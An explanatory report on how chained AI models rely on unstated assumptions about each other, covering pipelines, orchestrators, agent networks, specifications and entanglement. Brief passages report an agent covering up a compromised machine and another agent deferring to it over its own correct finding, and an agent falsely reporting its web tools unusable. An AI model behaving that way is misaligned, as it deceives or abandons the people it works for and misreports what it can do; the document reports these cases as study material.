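# Assumptions between chained AI models, and how misjudged capabilities break them

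## How AI models call one another and what each takes for granted

Many AI systems combine several models. One model's output may become another's input, or one model may divide a task among others. A law firm might use one model to find the relevant clauses in a contract and another to summarise them. A coding assistant may start extra copies of its own model to search different parts of a large program. Such systems work only if certain assumptions about their models hold. The law firm's first model must find the right clauses, and the coding assistant's copies must be able to search. Often nobody has written these assumptions down, and some turn out to be false.

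A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models (LLMs), networks that learn to predict text, are the most familiar kind, but a program that learned to label objects in photographs is also one. A *chain* is any system in which learned components pass outputs to one another or call one another, even if the connections branch or loop back. At each link, the *upstream* component produces an output and the *downstream* component uses it.

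### Three ways of joining models

The simplest arrangement is a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer decides beforehand which model runs after which. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes one that captions photographs. A visual detector checks the image for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each one it finds a confidence score. A language model, which never receives the image, turns the names of those objects into 500 plausible sentences and scores each for likelihood. A ranking model then compares the sentences with the image and picks one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word *workflow* for systems that follow "predefined code paths" and *agent* for systems in which the model directs the process. Some pipelines are large; the version of Baidu's self-driving system Apollo that Kästner and colleagues show contains 18 learned models.

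When the steps depend on the task, a model called an *orchestrator* can split the task and assign the parts to other models, called *workers*. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the programming assistant Claude Code as an example. Its main model writes and edits code, and starts workers in the background when it needs to search a large body of code. Each worker has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns only a summary of what it found. Workers in such systems generally cannot see the whole task, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, so a bad division of the work or a bad choice of worker affects everything that follows.

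In an open network, agents call agents that other people built. In the setting that Mittal (2026) describes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, any party may publish or call an agent, and the caller sees only the other agent's advertisement and replies. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, built controlled networks of this kind and studied more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios. Each agent in their runs is a model inside a *harness* (Claude Code, Codex or Cursor), the software that gives the model tools and executes its commands. The agent has its own documents, credentials and network access, and it acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests it serves. To get help, it looks up peers and their advertised capabilities in a directory and sends one of them a message.

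*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent systems differently, by who can talk to whom. Independent agents work alone until a final step pools their outputs, centralised systems route everything through an orchestrator, decentralised ones let peers exchange messages directly, and hybrids combine the last two. That scheme suits the study of how messages and errors travel, but for assumptions it matters more who could have checked them, and when. The engineer of a pipeline can test every pair of neighbouring models before release. An orchestrator pairs models while the system runs, so a given pairing may be untried, although the owner can still test each worker and read its prompt. In an open network, the caller has neither the time nor the access to do either. Real systems mix these forms, and an agent in an open network may well be an orchestrator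 with workers of its own.

### The format of a call and the behaviour behind it

However the models connect, each call has a format, which specifies the type and arrangement of the data that go in and come out. The visual detector in the captioning system takes an image and returns a list of object names, each with a score. Code can check that the output has this format, but that check doesn't show whether the objects are really in the picture. In one case that Kästner and colleagues take from an earlier study of the system, every message had the right format, but the detector reported, with fairly low confidence, a blender in a photograph that contained none. The language model included "A blender sitting on top of a cake" among its 500 sentences, in 108th place, and the ranking model chose it.

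An *interface* here means everything one component may rely on when it uses another, including the expected behaviour as well as the format. Published interfaces mostly cover the format. Mittal examines three of them: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which models reach outside tools; the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in which agents publish "cards" listing their skills; and ordinary function calling. All three specify the arguments to send and the shape of the result to expect, but none has a field for how often the result is right. In Mittal's hypothetical example, a planning agent delegates the summary of a contract's indemnification clauses to an agent that advertises that skill. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. It returns a well-organised summary that is wrong. This is a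 *silent failure*, a wrong result that is well formed and raises no error.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the gap formally for calls to tools. Suppose an agent asks a server to carry out something irreversible, say a payment, and receives only a timeout. Either the server made the payment and its reply got lost, or it never made the payment. Call these two histories h and h′. Let O(h) be what the agent observes after h, and A(h) the set of next actions that are safe after h. The interface is ambiguous when

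O(h) = O(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The agent has the same evidence in both histories, but no action is safe in both. Retrying pays the bill twice if the first payment went through, and not retrying leaves it unpaid if the payment failed. A stronger model may guess better which history is real, but no model can guarantee the right action from that evidence alone. A caller has much the same problem with a learned worker. If a correct summary and a wrong one look alike to the caller, it can't tell them apart by reasoning further about the summary. It needs another look at the contract, or at least a sound estimate of how often the summariser is right, so that it can decide whether the risk is worth taking.

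### Interface assumptions

The design of a chain depends on assumptions about behaviour that the published interface doesn't specify. An *interface assumption* is a belief about another component that must be true for a component, or for the whole chain, to work as intended. A belief in this sense doesn't require a mind and can be built into code. For example, a line of code that accepts any answer scoring above 0.8 relies on such answers being good enough, whether or not the programmer thought about it.

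Some of these assumptions are about the input. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent places rush orders for the larger number, the planning agent reorganises the factory around it, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their jobs competently, but each assumes the figure it received is correct.

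Other assumptions concern a worker's *capability*, meaning what it can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a wrong assumption about capability. The study ran JARVIS, a framework in which an LLM chooses specialised models for the parts of a request, with 26 candidate models on the same machine. The orchestrator chose ViLT-B32-VQA every time for tasks it had identified as answering questions about pictures. That model had an accuracy of 0.414, while another candidate, BLIP-VQA-B, reached 0.531 using about 6% more energy.

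A chain may also depend on a checker to catch upstream errors. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to judge whether an output is good will approve it without real scrutiny, and that the design assumes judging is a separate skill from producing. Spontaneous checking was limited in the networks that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied. Agents occasionally redid a peer's calculations, but no agent in any run fetched or queried a source again to test a peer's factual claim.

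The remaining kind of assumption is a component's estimate of its own ability, which it uses to decide whether to keep a task or pass it on, and whether to accept or decline a request. Although this is not strictly a belief about another component, it belongs with the other kinds because other components act on it. When a worker wrongly reports that it cannot do a job, for example, the caller ends up with a false belief about the worker.

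The same assumption can be held in different places, and the place determines who could find and fix it. Assumptions are hardest to find in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kästner and colleagues remark that some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. Such a model depends on those mistakes continuing, but the code doesn't show this dependence.

Assumptions in code are easier to read. They include thresholds and tables of measured performance, such as the one used by CAMO, a selector that Smirnova and colleagues built as an alternative to letting the orchestrator choose the model. CAMO keeps the models that suit the type of task and fit the energy budget, drops any that another model beats on both accuracy and energy, and picks the most accurate of the rest. Relying on the table still means assuming that each model will perform on the next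 request as it did on the test data.

A prompt can also contain assumptions about other models. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* gives an example of an orchestrator whose instructions name three specialists and their fields. One handles contact records and the sales pipeline, another handles campaigns and lead scoring, and the third handles notifications. Whoever maintains the system can correct such a list by editing a sentence, if someone notices it is out of date.

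An orchestrator can also judge a model by its name alone, using beliefs from its own training. By default, JARVIS shows the orchestrator how many "likes" each model has on the public repository Hugging Face, and the orchestrator mostly favours the popular ones. Smirnova and colleagues removed those counts. On object detection, the orchestrator then chose a model named DETR-R-101 in 99.82% of cases, explaining that it outperforms DETR-R-50, although the descriptions it had received made no such comparison. The harm from such beliefs varied by task. In a comparison on 100 prompts per task, choosing without the counts scored 71.1% on object detection, practically the same as the 71.3% for the more accurate of two CAMO settings. On questions about pictures, it scored 40.6% against 52.5%. The orchestrator was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these figures are better evidence of how the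 error arises than of how often current models make it.

*SAGE* (2026) presents a system whose orchestrator divides a request using only the names of the available agents and their actions. Its prompt omits the fuller descriptions to keep the input short. In such a design, a misleading name is enough to send a task to the wrong agent or action.

### Neighbouring failures and a test

Some failures between two models don't involve a false interface assumption. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) opens with a bug report from CrewAI, a framework for building such systems. A manager agent passed a structured dictionary where the schema expected a string. Software can detect this format mismatch without any information about what either agent can do, and the developer who reported it proposed a fixed message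 format as the remedy.

Conflicting goals can produce a bad outcome even when the relevant beliefs are correct. In a security scenario that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, an analyst agent established that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, whose role was to cover up the true source, isolated vpn-gw-1 instead and refused to change course. The analyst objected in writing but still entered vpn-gw-1 in the decisive field of its own report.

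Mittal distinguishes a deliberate attack, in which somebody plants a false belief, from an honest error, in which a model's confident wrong answer faithfully reports a mistaken belief. Honest errors can defeat classical methods for tolerating arbitrary faults, which run several copies of a component and outvote the bad ones on the assumption that the copies fail independently. Models with common training data tend to fail on the same inputs, so a majority of them can be wrong together even without an attacker. An intermediate case is a provider who knowingly exaggerates what an agent can do.

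Models also make ordinary errors, which can occur even when the caller's assumptions are correct. If a caller assumes that a worker model is wrong one time in ten, and that is the worker's actual error rate, then a wrong answer doesn't mean the caller misjudged the worker's capabilities.

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether each would have gone away if someone had corrected the belief and the component had acted on the correction, while every component's ability stayed the same. This counterfactual test is original to this report and not taken from the works cited. If the failure would have gone away, the assumption was at fault. If it would have remained, the cause was either a component too weak for the job or what some component was trying to achieve. The test requires the component to act on the correction because, in cases like the analyst's, the true belief was present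 but changed nothing.

Format mismatches and deceptions can both pass the test of whether a correct belief would have prevented the failure. A manager agent that understood the schema would have sent a string, and a caller that recognised an advertisement as exaggerated would have chosen a different model. One therefore also has to ask whether the belief was about behaviour or only about form, and whether anyone planted it.

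Wang ran a close version of the test as an experiment, with tools in place of learned workers, varying the interface while keeping the task, the injected fault and the language model fixed. When the interface supplied evidence of what had happened after a call, incorrect final claims fell by 27.8 percentage points across three families of models. The models were no more capable than before, but they had better information. The gain varied widely between models, which fits the condition that evidence helps only a model that acts on it.

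In one case from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a group of agents had to file the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, which took place after the models' training data ended. Only one agent had web access. After its built-in fetch tool was refused twice, that agent told the agent in charge that it could not verify the result and that its browsing tools were unusable. It never tried a request from the command line, and the run scored zero. In another run, the agent with web access used the command-line program curl and reported Spain's 1–0 win over Argentina, and the group scored full marks.

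That second agent ran in a different harness, Codex instead of Cursor, so the two runs are not directly comparable. But groups in which a Cursor agent was the only one with access averaged 0.67, so Cursor agents could find the answer and did in some runs. Correcting the agent's belief that it has no web access, and letting it act on the correction, removes the failure. In another run, no agent had access and the agents exchanged nearly the same messages, but their belief was true, so there was no assumption to correct.

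The doubtful case is from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which examines how orchestrators reword questions before passing them on. A user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, sent its worker a request for the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The worker returned 2015, which is correct for the song.

One possible cause of the failure is the orchestrator's false belief that the title refers to the song. Correcting it would have fixed everything, but the belief is about the world rather than a component, which makes the failure an ordinary error. A second is the worker's assumption that the request faithfully represented the user's question. Had the worker known that it might not, it could have asked for the original wording or flagged a doubt, but it could not have produced the right year, because its instructions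 never mentioned the book. A third is the assumption, implicit in the rewording, that the worker would do better with a more specific request than with the user's own words. Without that assumption, the orchestrator might have forwarded the question unchanged, and the worker might have found the book.

The verdict therefore depends on which belief is examined and on whether flagging a doubt counts as avoiding the failure. It is reasonable to read the failure as an ordinary error that went uncaught because of an assumption at the interface between models. *Lost in Delegation* offers some support for this reading. It says that a single agent suffers less from wrong additions to its own search queries because it can still see its earlier assumptions and the search results.

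### An invented example: reading a contract

An invented example combines these kinds of assumption and gives them numbers. A firm joins three learned components in a fixed pipeline. An extractor pulls the important clauses out of a contract, a summariser condenses them, and a checker reads the summary and sends back any it classifies as wrong. The figures below are *reliabilities*, the probabilities that an output is correct on a stated kind of input, except for the checker's, which is the share of wrong summaries it stops.

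| Component | Figure | What the figure takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 95% correct | The contract resembles those in the firm's tests |
| Summariser | 90% correct, given correct clauses | The extractor has delivered the right clauses, and all of them |
| Checker | believed to catch 80% of errors | The errors it meets resemble those behind the estimate |

The summariser's figure applies only when the clauses it receives are correct. It doesn't measure what happens when a clause is missing or garbled, and even a summary that is faithful to its input can be wrong if the input is wrong. If the summariser was trained only on correct clauses, its weights encode the assumption that clauses will be correct. The extractor, in turn, depends on later stages to catch anything it leaves out.

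The estimate depends most on the checker's 80%, the only one of the three figures that is assumed rather than measured. If the checker compares the summary only with the extracted clauses, it cannot detect a clause that the extractor dropped, however good it is at spotting bad summaries. The estimate also assumes that the checker does not tend to miss the same errors that the summariser tends to make, which is risky if both run on the same underlying model. The firm must also first define what "correct" means for a summary, since learned components seldom come with such a definition.

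How the parts are connected determines where the 80% figure is kept. In the fixed pipeline, the engineer keeps it, perhaps in a design document or in a rule that releases every summary the checker passes. If an orchestrator manages the same components, the figure becomes a line in its prompt or an association with the checker's name that it learned in training. If the firm rents the checker from an open network, it has only the provider's listing to go by, and current protocols include no field for such a number in the listing.

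## Why learned components come without a full specification

The law firm in the example could ask the supplier of its summariser for a *specification*, a statement that settles, for a given input, whether an output is acceptable. For a program that sorts names, one line would do. For a summary of indemnification clauses, the supplier could probably offer only some examples of good summaries and a test score. Kästner and colleagues argue that this lack is what makes systems of several learned models so hard to reason about. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

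1. Engineers can build, test and repair the parts of a system separately when, for each part, they can tell whether any given output is correct for the input that part received.
2. Engineers use machine learning largely for tasks on which nobody can write that judgement down.
3. They evaluate a learned component by its average accuracy on test examples instead.
4. The average accuracies of the parts do not combine into a guarantee for the whole.
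5. So engineers cannot establish that a chain of learned components works by examining the components one at a time.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, that accuracies don't combine. Without it, a full specification might be only one of several ways to divide a system safely, and measured accuracy would be the obvious alternative.

Test scores don't combine the way full specifications do, because a full specification covers every valid input. Suppose the extractor delivers the right clauses for every valid contract, and the summariser delivers a correct summary for every correct set of clauses. Then the two together are right on every valid contract, and nobody has to run them to know it. That conclusion no longer follows if the extractor is right on only 95% of the test contracts and the summariser on 90% of the test clauses. The summariser's errors might all fall on shipping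 contracts, which were rare in its test but might be nearly all the firm handles.

### Taxes, where each line is right or wrong

Kästner and colleagues contrast learned components with a conventional tax program that has one component for adjusted gross income, one for deductions and one that writes out the return. A return is either correct or wrong, and a program that got 98% of users right would count as broken. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies with the income component, since the deductions component handled the number it received correctly. Kästner and colleagues add that repairing a component should never make the system less correct, though it may expose a bug elsewhere that the old component had hidden.

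That last claim needs a qualification. If one component overstates income by $1,000 and another overstates deductions by $1,000, taxable income is still correct, and repairing only one component makes it wrong. But the engineer can then check the other component's output against what the tax rules require for its input, find the error, and repair that component too.

Language models can also fill in tax returns directly, but their average accuracy on individual lines reveals little about how many whole returns they get right. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of four models got 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns, often because a single mistake carried through the lines after it. Scores have since risen, and *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 with web search got 88.6% of cells (the entries on a form) and 66%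 of whole returns right. On PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which scores individual tax and benefit amounts for households, the leading model matched the reference exactly 95.0% of the time.

The share of correct cells in a set of tax returns doesn't determine the share of correct returns. In a test on returns for 2024, Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a program to do the calculation. The program got 91.4% of cells right, more than GPT-6 did when it filled in returns for 2025 directly, but only 35.3% of returns. It got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund was wrong.

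The same study also shows that models can write accurate programs when they have a specification. Han and colleagues had models turn the official forms and instructions into code with a separate function for each cell, ran the code on example returns with known values, and had the model rewrite any function whose result disagreed. GPT-6's program for 2025 then got every cell right on accountant-written returns that had not been used in the repairs. GPT-6 did not need the cell-by-cell repair, since its first draft already got 95% of returns right and ordinary debugging worked equally well. Across the other models, cell-by-cell repair beat ordinary debugging in some cases and lost to it in others, but every version had instructions exact enough to turn into code.

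Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with a reference program and found seven that behaved differently. The model was wrong in six of them, and the reference was wrong in the other, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 the instructions specify. Even a trusted implementation can be wrong, but the instructions showed which program was at fault. The second premise of the argument is therefore more about tasks than about models. Although a learned model wrote this tax program, engineers could check it cell by cell because the task came with a standard.

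### Captions, where nobody wrote the standard

Captioning a photograph has no such standard. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies the three-model system described earlier. A single model can now look at a photograph and describe it, but the older system is still a useful example because a person can read what passes between its parts. Its detector passes scored words, for activities such as "wearing" as well as objects, to a language model, which writes sentences for a ranker to choose from. All three models learned from photographs that each came with five captions written by people. Five people will describe the same photograph in five acceptable ways, and no rule separates those captions from unacceptable ones.

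The caption about a blender on a cake shows how hard it is to assign blame without a full specification. The detector was wrong about the blender, but its score of 0.57 was low enough to serve as a warning. The language model produced an odd sentence, but from words it should never have received. The ranker chose a sentence containing a doubtful word, but none of the sentences it rated highly was much good. Any of the three could be blamed or excused. The ranker would be at fault if the designers had required it to reject sentences with words scored below 0.6, and the detector would be at fault if they had required it to list only objects that are present, but they set neither requirement.

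A second photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", which is poor but not far off. Nushi and colleagues then corrected the detector's list by removing "computer" and giving the remaining words full scores. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear that sat on a keyboard, though the photograph contains no person. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them. Correcting the list had made the caption worse, an effect that work on harmful upgrades also treats formally.

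Nushi and colleagues paid people online to simulate better components, to find out which component most needed work. The workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs. They then corrected one component's output, and the rest of the system ran on the corrected version. For the detector, they added and removed words on its list. For the language model, they struck out sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. For the ranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. Finally, workers rated the new captions. The procedure cost $1,850 in total.

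| Component corrected by people | Photographs with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to matter most. The ranker has an advantage in this comparison because the people who replaced it chose the final caption. But they could choose from only ten sentences, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found none suitable.

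Correcting only the detector's activity words left 57.1% of photographs with a satisfactory caption, slightly fewer than correcting nothing. The difference could be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can backfire. The language model could still produce "A woman holding an office" from a corrected list of activities. Even when people corrected all three components, about one photograph in eight lacked a satisfactory caption. Some failed because the system's vocabulary had no word for what they showed, such as a guitar, and others because the language model did not generate the improbable sentences that unusual scenes required.

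Nushi and colleagues deliberately gave workers no instructions about whether accuracy should count for more than detail in a caption's overall rating, so the workers' opinions on each photograph replaced the missing specification. That works for a sample of 1,000, but it doesn't establish how good the caption for a new photograph is. A single accuracy figure is even less informative. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) later objected in *Towards Accountable AI* that such scores hide important shortcomings of a system.

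### Ordinary software has weak specifications too

The contrast with taxes may overstate how well ordinary software is specified. Most software libraries have informal documentation that covers part of their behaviour and omits side effects or memory use, and some have none. Kästner and colleagues raise this objection and accept most of it, but they maintain that one difference remains. Engineers can usually write a specification for ordinary code when a dispute makes one necessary, and any output that violates it is a bug. With a learned model, engineers expect some wrong outputs from the start, and on a hard enough problem they might be happy with 30% correct answers.

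Some ordinary software is even harder to specify. Kästner and colleagues draw on the study of *feature interactions*, unexpected behaviour that appears only when separately built features run together. The subject became prominent in the early 1990s, as telephone networks grew more complicated. Call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy. Call waiting keeps the call on the line and alerts the person who is already talking. Each feature works alone, but if a line has both, they respond to the same call, and neither feature's description specifies which should take priority.

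In the blogging software WordPress, one plugin looks for the tag "[:weather:]" and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. It is hard to write a better specification for each plugin. They could not run one after the other if both required the author's original text. But if both had to allow for any change an earlier plugin might make, there would be no guarantees about the result.

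Engineers divide such systems into components anyway, because nobody can hold the whole in mind, and the division mostly works. Kästner and colleagues answer the objection this way, arguing that learned components make an old problem worse and that the methods for living with it may carry over. On this reading, good results for each component cannot replace tests of the assembled system, but it doesn't follow that chains of learned models must fail.

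*Isolation*, one of the older methods, limits how components can affect each other. Android keeps apps out of one another's files and lets them communicate only through channels that the operating system controls. Learned components are mostly isolated already, since they exchange outputs and cannot alter each other's internals. But isolation did not prevent the blender error, because the false word travelled through a channel that the designers had left open on purpose.

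Another method is *default resolution*, a rule chosen in advance for settling conflicts that nobody has foreseen individually. In a car, the cruise control, the emergency braking and the map may each set a different speed, and the car can take the lowest. The designers only have to agree that slower is generally safer, without knowing which speed is correct. Captions can't be ordered by safety in this way. Kästner and colleagues point out that the ranker is in effect a learned form of resolution, and that it might learn, for example, to rank sentences about people lower. It would then resolve conflicts by a rule that nobody had written or checked. Default resolution is more promising where a cautious option exists. The law firm could send a contract to a lawyer whenever its checker rejects a summary, without deciding which of the two models was right.

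Agents built on language models also have feature interactions. Many agents load *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that different people write for particular kinds of task. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet skills. One recommends an add-on library for editing workbooks, and the other allows only Python's standard library for auditing them. The two are compatible as long as the agent remembers that they apply to different stages of the work. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, simply joining five skills into one text gave worse results than using no skill.

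Huang and colleagues built a program that uses language models to extract each instruction and the conditions under which it applies, look for conflicts, and write a merged skill. When two instructions conflict, the merged skill states when each applies or, if that isn't possible, which has priority. On three benchmarks, these merged skills scored 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points higher than ones that a model had drafted, criticised and revised. Finding the conflicts was the hard part. Human auditors found 24 incompatible pairs of instructions that a strict filter had missed. A wider search recovered 14 of them, but the other ten stayed in the merged instructions with no rule to resolve them.

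### Whether a prompt is a specification

People can now write down much more of what they want from a learned component than they could in 2016, because they can tell language models in prose what to do. This may partly undermine the second premise. *What You See Is What It Does* (2025) contains the line "Specifications are back, even if they are now called 'prompts.'" Nobody could explain to the captioning system's detector what counted as a blender, but the law firm can tell its summariser to name the party that indemnifies and the party that benefits.

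Writing down what one wants is only part of a specification, however. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should achieve, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify a result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, because anyone can substitute an answer back into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear request, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't use it to rule out "Mississippi". The firm's request for a summary also lacks a solution specification. Sometimes one is easy to add, as when a request for a program that counts a word comes with files in which the count is known. For prose, the usual addition is a required output format, which mostly constrains syntax and leaves the meaning unchecked.

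Prompts also leave parts of the task unstated. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context don't determine a single intended sequence of actions. A request can be underspecified even when every word in it is clear. "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday" doesn't specify the price, the hour or whether a change of planes is acceptable, so an agent has to assume something about each.

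In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models fill such gaps. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated only ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for those that apply under particular conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers may never notice that they depend on these correct guesses, so the guesses become especially well-hidden interface assumptions. They were also fragile. When the model version changed, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

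Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as prompts grew longer. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and others of that generation, and newer ones may well handle long instructions better. Detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) records 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem as written but passed it when the description was less complete. In one case, the wording of a constraint resembled a memorised solution that was wrong.

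Even a much longer document, such as the Model Spec in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, can leave room for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full text of the 2025 version to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each whether particular responses complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. The three together had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles.

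Zhang and colleagues made these cases hard by setting two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Judges would presumably agree more often about everyday requests. But a chain most needs a verdict in hard cases, and there the result of applying a prose standard depends on the judge. If the law firm gave its checker ten pages on what makes a good summary, the checker would apply its own interpretation of them, and a different model might pass summaries that the first one stops.

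## How one model comes to depend on another's errors

Even when nobody has specified what an upstream component should deliver, a downstream component can adapt to what it does deliver, including its mistakes. Suppose the law firm's extractor regularly files limits on liability under "indemnities". The firm trains its summariser on this extractor's output, with lawyers' summaries as the correct answers, and the summariser learns that an "indemnity" mentioning a sum of money is a limit on liability. The chain works well until the firm installs a better extractor, which files both kinds of clause correctly. The summariser then starts to describe genuine indemnities as limits whenever they mention a sum. Correcting the upstream error has made the final output worse, as it did with the teddy-bear caption.

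This dependence of one learned component on the particular behaviour of another, including its errors, is called *entanglement*. The summariser relied on the extractor's mistake continuing, but nobody wrote that down. Entanglement can also arise in agents that learn alongside a bank of skills. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the model can specialise in the skills it trained with and then do worse when the skills change but the model doesn't.

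Retraining the summariser on the new extractor's output would probably fix the law firm's chain. In other cases, the chain performs worse than before even after retraining.

### When retraining is not enough

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies systems whose models are trained separately, each on the outputs of the models before it. Engineers often have to work this way, for example because a cloud provider owns the upstream model or because hundreds of other models use it. Each model has its own fixed test. Replacing an upstream model is a *self-defeating improvement* if the new model does at least as well on its test but some downstream model does worse on its own test than it did originally, even after engineers retrain every downstream model on the new outputs by the same method as before.

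To locate the cause, Wu and colleagues split up the downstream model's expected error. Their split uses four error rates on the downstream task, none lower than the one before it:

- R₀ is the lowest error any model could reach from the original data.
- R₁ is the lowest error any model could reach from the inputs the downstream model receives.
- R₂ is the lowest error within the family of models the engineers are using.
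- R₃ is the error of the model that training actually produced.

The distance from the best possible result is then

R₃ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂).

The *upstream error*, R₁ − R₀, comes from information that never reaches the downstream model in usable form. The *approximation error*, R₂ − R₁, comes from the limits of the model family, and the *estimation error*, R₃ − R₂, comes from limited data and imperfect training. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of these errors.

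Wu and colleagues illustrate upstream error with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs and passes its internal description of each image to a second model, which identifies dog breeds. An update might make the first model better at separating cats from dogs by making its descriptions of all dogs nearly identical. This removes the differences between breeds, and retraining the second model cannot recover them.

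A hypothetical cold store shows how approximation error can rise. The store is equally often too cold (1°C), right (5°C) or too warm (9°C). An upstream model estimates the temperature from sensor data, and a downstream model must raise an alarm when the store is too cold or too warm. The old upstream model has a fault that makes it report 0°C when the store is too warm. The downstream model can learn only a single threshold, and "alarm below 3°C" is right every time. A new upstream model reports all three temperatures correctly. The downstream model must now raise an alarm at both the lowest and the highest reported temperatures, and no single threshold gets more than two of the three cases right. Correcting the upstream fault has therefore raised the downstream error from zero to a third.

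Giving the downstream model two thresholds removes that problem, but estimation error can still cause failures. If the training data include no stores that were too warm, the model learns the lower threshold but has no evidence for an upper one. This gap was harmless with the old upstream model, which reported warm stores as 0°C and so set off the alarm anyway, but with the new upstream model the alarm stays silent when a store is too warm.

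Dependence on errors also arises when two upstream models feed the same downstream model. Suppose two models screen ten contracts, four of which contain a risky clause. Model *u* flags those four and wrongly flags four of the six safe ones, so it is right on six contracts. Model *v* flags the four risky contracts and the other two safe ones, so it is right on eight. A downstream model that flags a contract only when both do is right on all ten. Engineers then replace *u* with a more accurate model that makes the same decisions as *v*. This raises the first model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but the downstream model now receives the same information twice, so its best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

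Wu and colleagues call the cause *upstream compatibility error*, the part of the upstream error that arises because *v* is not the best possible model to pair with the current *u*. In the example, it rises from zero to 20 percentage points even though *v* has not changed. They suggest that real systems may have such dependencies when their models predict related things, such as whether someone will click on an advertisement and whether they will then buy the product.

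### The detector that saw cars less well

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. A depth model estimates each point's *disparity*, the shift in its position between the two images, which is larger for nearer objects. Software converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in it.

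The old depth model had learned to minimise errors in depth, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The new model did better on the disparity test, where the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each depth model's output. The scores below are average precision in three dimensions, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

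| Detector | With the old depth model | With the new depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on near ones | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on near ones | 44.10 | 46.14 |

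The car detectors probably lost accuracy because the new depth model they depend on was worse at long range, and most cars in the data are fairly far away. The model's disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres. The loss in detection accuracy is only about one point, though it appears with both types of detector.

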